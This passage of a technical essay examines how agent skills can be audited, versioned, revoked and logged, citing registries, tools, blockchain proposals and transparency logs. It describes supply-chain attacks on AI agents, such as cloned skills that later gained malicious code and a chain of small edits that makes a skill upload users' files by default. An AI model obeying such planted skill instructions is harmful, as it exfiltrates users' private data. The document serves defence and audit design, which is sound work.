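These figures are rough. The lowest is certainly too low, since it counts only one update for a skill with 72 versions. The other two may be too high for a registry, because developers often make several commits before they publish a release. But Huang and colleagues left out commits labelled as typo fixes, which would also void an audit. Most of the skills were less than a year old, so the totals cover only their early history.

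At 56 cents per automated review, the repeat audits would cost between $75,000 and $410,000 in total. If a person spent an hour on each review instead, the audits would take between 75 and 410 working years. Voiding an audit whenever the hash changes is therefore reasonable for scanners but impossible for a registry that wants five people to read every version of every skill.

Auditors could reduce their workload by skipping any version that its developer replaces within seven days. Developers tend to edit skills in bursts, and 83% of the gaps between consecutive edits in Huang and colleagues' data were shorter than a week. A typical skill with nine versions has eight gaps, of which one or two are longer than a week. Counting the latest version, auditors would examine two or three versions instead of nine.

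*GitSkills* (2026) found that 50.5% of the skill files it collected from GitHub were identical to another file in the collection. One audit could serve every identical copy of a skill, but SIGIL audits each copy separately.

### Whether small edits matter

Strict voiding would be hardest to defend if most edits had no effect on the agent. Wang, Zhao and colleagues compared the first and last versions of 2,608 skills and found that 14% of the revisions changed only prose, while another 19% changed examples or code but no rule or procedure. In a sample of revisions limited to prose or examples, the rate at which models followed the skill's existing rules changed by less than two percentage points. So perhaps a third of revisions would void an audit with little change in what the agent does.

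The test measured only whether models still followed the old rules, so it could miss a malicious sentence that left those rules intact and added something new. The team's program for sorting edits also missed most lines that state a prohibition or a condition, so a registry could not rely on such a program to decide which edits are harmless.

At least 55% of revisions added or removed a rule or procedure, and a single line of this kind can matter a great deal. Across 16 open models, revisions that added a rule raised the share of answers that followed it by 41 percentage points. In the four models tested on this point, adding only that line to the old version produced about two thirds of the effect. Removing a rule lowered compliance with it by 27 to 33 points. Deleting a line such as "never send a file without asking" is a tiny edit, but the audit's conclusion may no longer hold after it.

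An edit's purpose, like its length, is a poor guide to its importance. Huang and colleagues ran two scanners on skills before and after 876 commits that developers had made to improve security. With one scanner, the number of serious warnings fell in 15% of cases and rose in 13%; with the other, it fell in 11% and rose in 7%. Either the fixes did little or the scanners could not recognise them. In both cases someone has to read the change, so it is worth asking how little they need to read.

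### Auditing only the difference

Rust programmers already have a tool for this, Mozilla's cargo-vet. A reviewer examines one version of a package in full and records the result. When a new version appears, the tool shows what has changed, and the reviewer can record an audit of only the changes. Before a team builds its software, cargo-vet checks that an unbroken chain of audits connects a full review to the version in use. Teams can import one another's audits, so a large company's review of a popular package may save other teams the work.

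cargo-vet identifies packages by version number. That is safe because Rust's main registry never lets a publisher replace a version that is already out. Many sources of skills make no such promise. Another Rust tool, cargo-crev, ties each signed review to a digest of the package's source files, and the reviewer also states how thoroughly they read the code and how well they understood it. Users choose which reviewers to trust, and that trust can extend to people whom those reviewers trust.

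A delta audit for skills would need the chain from cargo-vet and the digests from cargo-crev. Suppose an auditor has passed the CSV skill with hash *r*, and the developer then changes "hello" to "Hello" in heading.txt, which changes the hash to *r′*. An auditor compares the two lists of file hashes, sees that only heading.txt differs, reads the changed line and signs a record that the step from *r* to *r′* is acceptable. The loader computes *r′* from the user's files and accepts them if it finds both the full audit of *r* and the audit of the step. The old audit still lapses for the new files, but an auditor only has to review the change to replace it.

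SIGIL could adopt this by charging for the length of the changed text instead of the whole skill. The fee for auditing a typo fix would then fall almost to the flat payment, *a*, for each auditor. This would sometimes underpay auditors, who may have to read the surrounding text to understand a change.

The nearest existing tool for skills is rosie, from the makers of the web framework Astro. According to Astro's *security* page, rosie shows the user's agent the full text of a skill at the first installation and only the differences at each update. It also warns if a publisher has moved an old version label to new content. The agent reviews the text and reports to the user, but this produces no signed record that others could use. This review also relies on the model that an attacker would be trying to mislead, although rosie tells the agent to treat the text as material to review and not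 as instructions.

### How small changes add up

A reviewer who sees only differences can approve a series of reasonable steps that leads somewhere unreasonable. The CSV skill might change like this:

| Change | The developer's reason | What the skill can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Read the place to save summaries from a settings file | Teams use different folders | Write outside its usual folder |
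| Accept web addresses as places to save | Some teams use online storage | Send a summary over the internet if the user enters an address |
| Save the original table with each summary | Readers want to check the figures | Send the whole file as well |
| Put a default address in the settings file | New users find the setup confusing | Send every new user's files to the developer |

The last change adds one line to a settings file, and the skill now uploads private data by default. An auditor who read the whole skill would see this, but one who hadn't read the rest might mistake the line for a convenience.

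Skills from honest developers also drift over time. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) found that developers add to skills far more often than they remove from them. In Wang, Zhao and colleagues' sample, 60% of revised skills ended up longer. The median skill grew by only 18 words but the average was 101, so a minority grew a lot. After enough additions, the full audit at the start of the chain no longer describes the current skill.

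Mistakes also accumulate along the chain. If one delta audit in a hundred is wrong and the errors are independent, a chain of twenty audits has an 18% chance of containing at least one wrong approval.

A registry can limit both problems by having auditors compare each new version with the last one that somebody read in full, rather than the one just before it. In the example, the auditor of the fourth change would then see all four together. The registry could also require a full audit after every tenth release and whenever a skill requests a new permission, which would catch the second change. If a delta audit costs a tenth as much as a full one, one full audit and nine delta audits cost as much as 1.9 full audits, while strict voiding would require ten full audits. That saving of about four fifths seems worth the extra risk for most skills, provided that the full audits happen.

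### Similarity fingerprints

An ordinary hash shows that two skills differ but not by how much. In *The Decomposition Is the Fingerprint*, Liu, Wu and Li (2026) propose a 120-byte fingerprint that changes only slightly when the skill does. Software compares two fingerprints by counting the bits that differ. Each fingerprint has separate parts for a skill's instructions, code and tool declarations, so a difference confined to one part shows where the skill changed.

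In a test on 4,950 pairs of skills, the method ranked a related pair as closer than an unrelated pair about 97% of the time. It still recognised skills after someone had reworded the instructions, renamed things or reorganised the code, but it failed when someone had independently rewritten a skill in another language.

Letting an old audit stand because the new fingerprint is close to the old one would be a serious mistake, since a tampered copy of a good skill is close to the original by design. On a set of 906 skills with injected instructions, fingerprinting correctly matched the bad skills to known relatives. Under a "close enough" rule, those skills would have inherited the audits of the skills they imitated. Liu and colleagues state that the fingerprint shows where a skill came from, not whether it is safe.

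Used with that limit in mind, it could make delta audits cheaper. When a skill has no history, a registry could search for its nearest audited relative and give the auditor only the differences. The same search would alert the registry when a stranger publishes a near-copy of a popular skill.

### The clones that turned malicious

The attack that Zenity Labs describes in *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* began with near-copies of this kind. On 5 July 2026, the marketplace skills.sh first recorded installations of cloned skills for Paperclip, a popular AI tool. At that point the clones were exact copies of the real skills. The attacker added malicious code elsewhere in the same repository on 6 July and to the skills themselves on 11 July. Zenity Labs noticed the attack late on 1 August, and the platforms removed everything within 12 hours of hearing about it. The 1.7 million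 downloads mentioned earlier include repeat installations, so the number of victims is unknown.

An audit on 5 July would have been right to pass the skills. If it had been tied to the skills' names, it would have covered the malicious versions for 21 days. A loader that checked content hashes would have refused the new files from 11 July until somebody examined them, and a delta audit would have shown the reviewer the new instructions. Strict voiding works best in cases like this, and three weeks of exposure is a lot to accept to avoid some repeat audits.

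A hash of the skill folders doesn't cover the rest of the repository. From 6 to 11 July, it would have matched the legitimate originals even though the repository around them already contained malware.

### Waiting before trusting a change

Some users skip the new audit and wait, hoping others will find any problem first. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *We pinned every AI skill we run to a hash*, describe how their small firm, Workloft, does this. Every morning, a script computes and compares hashes for 60 skills, plugins and similar packages, which takes about six seconds. If something has changed, the firm gets a message listing the files. Nobody can approve the new version for 14 days unless they give a written reason. In a test with ten planted cases, the script got all ten right. Like SIGIL's test on tampered copies, this confirms that comparing hashes works, but Alfred and Bob add that somebody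 still has to read the changes.

A 14-day wait would not have been enough against the Paperclip clones. A user who saw the change on 11 July could have approved it on 25 July, a week before Zenity Labs noticed anything. The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python. People there caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour, so a one-day wait would have been more than enough.

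How long it helps to wait therefore depends on how closely others are watching. Researchers and companies examine new PyPI packages as they appear. Skills have fewer observers, and a rarely used skill may have none, in which case waiting achieves nothing. A waiting period works best alongside audits, because it gives auditors time to work and lets them skip versions that developers replace within days.

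### Urgent fixes and automatic updates

Waiting for an audit leaves users at risk when the new version repairs a dangerous flaw. Under SIGIL, the old version stays available until the new one passes its audit, but it still has the flaw, and an attacker can compare the two versions to find it. Shen and colleagues say that timely reviews will require a large enough pool of auditors. If five auditors take a week to come forward, users are exposed for that week.

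Automatic updates avoid this delay by giving every user the new version as soon as it appears. They also give an attacker who controls a popular skill immediate access to everyone who has it. Anyone who installed a Paperclip clone on 5 July and let it update automatically would have received the malicious version on 11 July. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* lists "Update Drift" as a separate risk and recommends pinning versions and checking hashes to counter it.

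Most updates are not urgent, which favours waiting for an audit by default. An annotator labelled 120 revisions for Wang, Zhao and colleagues. Of these, 28% added content and 18% corrected an error, and only some of those errors can be security flaws. Another 20% followed a change in code or tools. Waiting on these can cause a different problem, because a safe old version may stop working when the tool it describes changes.

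In a real emergency, a registry could move a fix to the front of the queue and ask for a delta audit, which might take minutes for a change of a few lines. OWASP suggests requiring two people to approve an emergency update, so that one stolen account is not enough to push malware through the fast route. The registry could also make the approval expire after a few days, after which a normal audit would have to replace it. Until the fix arrives, a user can switch the skill off or return to an earlier audited version that lacks the flaw. The earlier version needs no new audit because its files still have the same hash. The registry must be able to withdraw the flawed version's audit, because that version's files have not changed either.

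## Who keeps the audit records and makes the check compulsory

Withdrawing an audit protects users only if their software checks for the withdrawal and then refuses to load the skill. The same is true of hashes, signatures and proofs. If a loader skips the check, or shows a warning that the user clicks past, a tampered skill runs as if there were no cryptography. On ClawHub's *Openclaw Ledger* page, for example, the install command appeared below a notice that the skill had been flagged. Of the scanners ClawHub uses, VirusTotal had rated that version benign and OpenClaw's own scanner had rated it suspicious.

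### Who could require the check

Agent makers have the most direct control, because they write the loader. Shen and colleagues build SIGIL's loader into the AI provider's service, as the only route by which a skill can reach the model. A rule enforced there also covers a skill folder that a colleague emails, which never passes through a marketplace. But Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) reports that more than 70 agent platforms support the format and that people have published a million skills. An agent that required an accepted audit record would at first refuse most of those skills, and its users could move to one that didn't. Agent makers are therefore more likely to start by giving unaudited skills fewer permissions.

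Marketplaces can refuse to list a skill, but they can't stop anyone from copying it from GitHub. Employers can decide what runs on work computers, and some already review skills. *Agent Skills*, Jones's article for the foundation that now hosts the standard, describes how staff at the marketing company Brainlabs submit skills for human review before the company distributes them. The Decoder's *Anthropic publishes Agent Skills as an open standard for AI platforms* reports that administrators on Claude's business plans can manage skills centrally and push them to every user. Pushing approved skills doesn't block others, so an employer would also need a setting that does.

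A standards body can write the rule but can't force developers to follow it. Zhou's *DVS* draft requires an agent to reject a skill from outside the publisher's declared address, but it can't prevent an agent from loading one anyway. The foundation does own the Agent Skills name and logo, and could reserve them for loaders that pass a test, such as refusing a tampered skill. Employers will probably act first, since they bear the losses and don't have to persuade customers.

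Users can also impose the check on themselves. SkillLedger, an open-source toolchain, adds hooks to Claude Code, OpenClaw and other software. Before a new skill can load, the hooks check its signature, build history, entry in a public log and permissions, and by default they block a skill that fails.

However, SkillLedger's documentation misdescribes the attack it uses to justify this. It states that attackers "silently swapped" 341 ClawHub skills for malware, but OWASP describes mass uploads to a registry that required no signature or review. A publisher who uploads malware from the start can also sign it, so requiring signatures would have stopped few of these attackers. SkillLedger's list of known threats and its monitoring of running skills might have caught some malicious skills, but its signature identifies who built a skill and doesn't record an auditor's verdict.

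### Records on a public ledger

Loaders also need somewhere to look up the records. A public blockchain is attractive because no single company can quietly alter or delete an entry. Several proposals would register skills or tools on Ethereum. They use the ERC process, through which developers agree on common interfaces. *ERC-8239* proposes a registry of skills, and *ERC-8257* (Sears and Ghods, 2026) proposes one for online tools. *ERC-8338* (Yang, 2026) would tie a blockchain token to the exact files of a skill.

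| Proposal | What the ledger commits to | What it doesn't record | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-8239 | The hash of a manifest, which describes the skill and can include hashes of its files | Whether the skill is safe | Proposal with contracts on a test network (May 2026) |
| ERC-8257 | The hash of a manifest describing a tool and its price | The code on the tool's server | Draft (June 2026) |
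| ERC-8338 | One hash of the main document, another covering every file, and a version number | Anyone's opinion of the skill | Proposal with a contract on a test network (July 2026) |

ERC-8239 lets people attest that an agent used a skill in a particular job. The attestation names the skill and the job but not the version. A commenter on the proposal pointed out that a publisher could build a reputation with a safe version and then change the manifest under the same skill number. The registry keeps the current manifest hash, so a reader could work out which version was current when someone made the attestation, but the agent might have been using an older copy. The commenter also doubted that honest reviewers would pay blockchain fees to leave feedback, since people trying to manipulate the ratings have more to gain.

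Another participant suggested a demonstration in which an agent refuses an upgrade because too few reviewers have examined it. An audit system needs this kind of compulsory check, but the proposal's author was unsure whether the standard should include rules for installers.

The tools in ERC-8257 run on their owners' servers, so an owner can replace a tool's code at any time. The manifest hash would still match, because it covers only the tool's description. Only a tool's creator can remove it from the registry, so a warning about a malicious tool would have to go somewhere else.

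ERC-8338 suits audits best. Yang suggests that attestations include the hash of the whole package and its version number, so that an old attestation still points to the files it covered. An auditor could do the same. Encrypting a skill with a new key changes the package hash, as it does SIGIL's identifiers, but Yang's format also lists a hash of each encrypted file's original content, which an auditor could cite instead.

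None of the three records audit verdicts. The Solana registry that ClawKit lists does, on a scale from "secure" to "critical", but it accepts them from anyone whose wallet holds a particular token. Holding the token doesn't show that an auditor is competent.

### Whether the records need a blockchain

The table gives the full timings for fetching and checking a skill in SIGIL's tests, with 100 runs on each kind of storage.

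| Storage | Type | Average | 95% of runs finished within |
|---|---|---|---|
| immudb | Tamper-evident database | 51.7 ms | 98.1 ms |
| Tessera | Transparency log | 65.8 ms | 138.3 ms |
| Ethereum Sepolia | Test blockchain | 80.1 ms | 86.0 ms |
| Solana | Blockchain | 157.6 ms | 223.4 ms |

The differences in lookup time are too small to justify choosing one store over another for a single skill. They add up if the loader checks every installed skill at startup, since SIGIL makes a separate request for each. Twenty requests made one after another would take about one second with immudb and three with Solana. A loader could avoid most of that delay by sending the requests together.

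Shen and colleagues need a blockchain because they want stakes, votes and penalties to work without a central administrator. Storing the records doesn't require a blockchain. A registry that accredits auditors by checking their qualifications, and holds no deposits from them, could use an ordinary transparency log and avoid paying a transaction fee for every verdict and revocation.

### What marketplaces and vendors record

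The marketplace skills.sh displays verdicts from several security companies. Its *proof* (2026) page shows a "Pass" from Socket, dated 13 April. The package address on the page ends in a hash of 40 hexadecimal digits, the length of a standard git hash. The page doesn't show which files the hash covers, so a loader couldn't reliably recompute it. skills.sh's *ledger* (2026) page shows Gen's verdict on another skill, with a date, a risk level of "SAFE" and reasons for the rating. Gen is the company behind Salát's proposal for hashing folders.

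ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026) page for the Solana audit registry's own skill rates the skill "suspicious", partly because it needs undeclared access to a cryptocurrency wallet. The page gives the version number, the date and the language model used for the verdict, but no hash. As with cargo-vet, a version number is enough to identify what was scanned only if publishers can't replace a version. ClawHub's VirusTotal verdicts refer to a hash of the packaged skill, so ClawHub could presumably put the same hash beside its other verdicts.

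NVIDIA has a stricter process for the skills it releases. According to NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills*, a scanner looks for security problems, and a second program checks whether the catalogue already has a similar skill. Agents then attempt tasks in a sandbox with and without the skill. If the skill doesn't improve their results, it isn't ready for release, even if it seems safe. Finally, NVIDIA signs the skill's whole folder.

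The signature covers more than the scan did, because the scanner leaves out some folders, including those with evaluation material. A valid signature shows that NVIDIA released these files, even if the scanner didn't read all of them. The signature ties a report to that version of the skill only if the report is inside the signed folder, rather than just linked. NVIDIA asks users to verify the signature before installation, either themselves or through their automated build systems, so the check is compulsory only where users require it.

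### A company's own mirror or lockfile

A company can keep its own records. Like Trail of Bits, OWASP recommends an internal registry of approved skills, and an inventory of what the company has installed. The company's loaders then need to trust only that registry, which can keep working when a public marketplace is down.

A lockfile is a simpler record that lists the hash of each installed skill, so software can compare the files with the list. gskill, a tool for managing skills, can recompute the hashes and make an automated build fail if anything has changed. At Workloft, the small firm whose daily check the previous section described, none of the 60 skills and packages had been pinned as a whole until this month. Alfred and Bob also tried the firm's existing configuration scan on six of their planted changes, and it missed all six.

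Workloft's script runs at four in the morning. If someone altered a skill at five, an agent could use it for 23 hours before the next check. A loader that hashed the files at each load would close that gap. A lockfile records only what the company installed. If the original was malicious, the hashes will still match every day, so each entry also needs an audit record. The company must also keep collecting revocations from outside, or its mirror will continue to supply skills that others have withdrawn.

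### Revoking a verdict when the files haven't changed

Suppose an auditor passes the CSV skill in December, and in January someone discovers that one of its instructions makes agents upload users' files. The content hash still matches, the auditor's signature is valid and the record doesn't expire until March. Only a revocation can stop a loader from accepting the skill. The three kinds of revocation on OWASP's list differ in what else they stop:

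| What went wrong | What the registry revokes | What else stops loading |
|---|---|---|
| One version is harmful | Its content hash | Exact copies under other names |
| Someone stole a signing key | The key | Everything signed with it, including honest work |
| A publisher proves malicious | The publisher | All the publisher's skills |

An attacker can get around a revoked content hash by changing one byte of the skill, which gives it a new hash. This works only where loaders run unaudited skills, because a loader that requires an audit for every new hash would block the changed version until it was audited.

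Revoking an auditor's key is the bluntest of these, because it voids every verdict the auditor ever signed. If a transparency log shows that a record existed before the key was stolen, the registry can let that record stand. An anonymous auditor has no public key on the record to revoke, so the registry would have to withdraw the verdict instead, identifying it by its content hash and nullifier.

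OWASP would let loaders reuse a saved answer about revocations for a limited time, but it doesn't suggest a limit. If the limit is 24 hours and the loader checks again only when the saved answer expires, a user will keep loading a revoked skill for 12 hours on average and 24 at most. With a limit of one hour, the average falls to 30 minutes, but the loader must check 24 times as often.

The loader could instead download the full list of revoked hashes, which avoids telling the registry which skills the user has. Ten thousand SHA-256 hashes take 320 kilobytes, and later downloads need only the additions. The registry must include a date in the list it signs, because otherwise an attacker could keep supplying an old list.

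### When the user is offline

Suppose the revocation list expires after 24 hours, and a laptop downloads it at 9 a.m. on Monday, then loses its connection. At 10 a.m. the registry revokes the CSV skill. The laptop can still check the skill's hash and the auditor's signature offline, but it can't receive the revocation, so the skill will keep loading until the list expires at 9 a.m. on Tuesday.

The loader then has to either refuse the skill or carry on with old information. If it refuses, a long registry outage will disable every agent that depends on it. If it carries on, an attacker can keep a revoked skill in use by blocking the user's connection to the registry.

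Most agents use a model on a remote server, so a working agent usually has a connection. If only the registry is unreachable, that is suspicious, and the loader should refuse to load the skill or at least deny it access to the network and sensitive files. For an agent with a local model on a closed network, an administrator could bring in a signed list on a memory stick each day and choose a longer time limit for skills with few permissions.

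### Exposing a registry that shows people different records

A dishonest registry, or an intruder who controlled it, could tell most users that the CSV skill is revoked while telling one target that its audit is still valid. Both answers could carry the registry's valid signature. OWASP's sample code for checking a transparency log wouldn't detect this, because it accepts whatever entries the log's server returns for a skill, and the server could return false entries to one user.

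A proper check uses a Merkle tree of the log's entries. The log's operator signs the tree's root together with the number of entries, and sends each record with the hashes the loader needs to recompute the root.

Suppose two users, Alice and Bob, each hold a signed root for a log of 1,000,000 entries. If the roots differ, the operator has signed two versions of the log, and the two signatures prove this to anyone. If Bob's root instead covers 1,000,050 entries, the operator has to supply a short proof that Bob's list begins with all of Alice's entries in the same order. The operator couldn't produce this proof after changing or removing any of Alice's entries.

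This works only if Alice and Bob compare roots, which ordinary users won't do. Independent organisations can act as witnesses instead. Each witness signs a new root only after confirming that the root extends the last one the witness signed, and loaders accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

If there are *n* witnesses and a loader requires *k* signatures, two conflicting histories need 2*k* signatures between them. An honest witness will sign only one history, so the operator needs at least 2*k* − *n* dishonest witnesses who will sign both. With five witnesses and three required signatures, one dishonest witness is enough. If loaders require four signatures, the operator needs three dishonest witnesses, but the log can't issue a new root when two witnesses are unavailable.

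A log never deletes anything, so the original "pass" stays in it after a later entry revokes the skill. Proof that the "pass" is in the log doesn't show that the skill is still approved. The registry should also log each new revocation list, and the loader should require a recent one. SkillLedger already checks skills against a log built with Tessera, the software used in SIGIL's test. Anyone can host a copy of the SkillLedger service with their own signing key. A company using its own log internally may not need witnesses, but outsiders relying on that log would.

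### Where the Agent Skills standard stands

Anthropic gave the Agent Skills standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, on 22 October 2026. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies will maintain it as individuals. On 24 October, the specification still had no field for a hash, a signature or an audit. An author can put any of these in the free-form metadata, but no agent has to read them. The standard's validation tool checks that the metadata is valid and follows the naming rules.

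The specification also has no version number, as KIberblick's *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation* (2026) points out, so an auditor can't state which version they audited against. If a later edition told agents to load a new kind of file automatically, nobody could tell from an old audit record whether the auditor had taken that behavior into account.

Anthropic has proposed that the maintainers start with numbered releases, a formal process for proposals, and security guidance for people who write and install skills. Guidance wouldn't require a loader to refuse anything. Jones's article discusses neutral governance and the sharing of skills within companies but doesn't mention signing or audits. On the day it accepted Agent Skills, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) also took on OpenSandbox, a project from Alibaba for running agents safely, but it has announced no project for audit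 records.

The closest thing to a common hash is in the Cloudflare-led draft for listing skills on websites. According to specification.website's *Agent Skills discovery*, version 0.2.0 gives a SHA-256 hash for each skill, which can be a single SKILL.md file or an archive. AgentSkills CLI, an independent installer, makes checking the hash mandatory. Evil Martians' example refers to a schema on the agentskills.io domain, which now belongs to the foundation, so the draft would be a natural starting point. But the hash comes from the website that lists the skill, so an attacker who takes over the site can change both, and the loader can detect this only if it also checks for an auditor's signature on the hash.

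Projects have meanwhile invented their own formats. NVIDIA puts its signature in a file called skill.oms.sig, SkillLedger has its own package and lockfile, and skills.sh's *Agent Supply Chain Integrity* page offers a skill that writes hashes to INTEGRITY.json. A loader would have to understand all of them or ignore some. A common standard would need to settle at least five matters:

| Matter | What exists now | What the standard must decide |
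|---|---|---|
| Folder hashing | Several incompatible rules | How to treat paths, links, line endings and excluded files |
| Record format | Separate files from each project | Which fields an auditor must sign |
| Accreditation | Each marketplace chooses its own scanners | How to publish a list of accepted auditors, and who may issue one |
| Expiry | Periods that each service sets, such as MolTrust's 90 days | The longest period allowed, and what a loader does afterwards |
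| Revocation | OWASP's recommendations | Who may revoke, how old a saved status may be, and what happens offline |

Hashing is the easiest to settle, because developers can test whether their tools produce the same hashes. Yang published six sample packages made from one real skill and reports that five separate machines reproduced them byte for byte. The foundation could publish similar samples with awkward file names, links and line endings, and require every loader to get the same hashes.

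Accreditation is harder because someone has to decide whose judgement counts. Companies that sell scanners will want a place on any official list, and the maintainers' employers make agents that would have to follow it. The foundation could avoid choosing auditors by standardising only the format of the list. A bank could then accept three auditors it has vetted, while an agent maker ships a longer list for everyone else.
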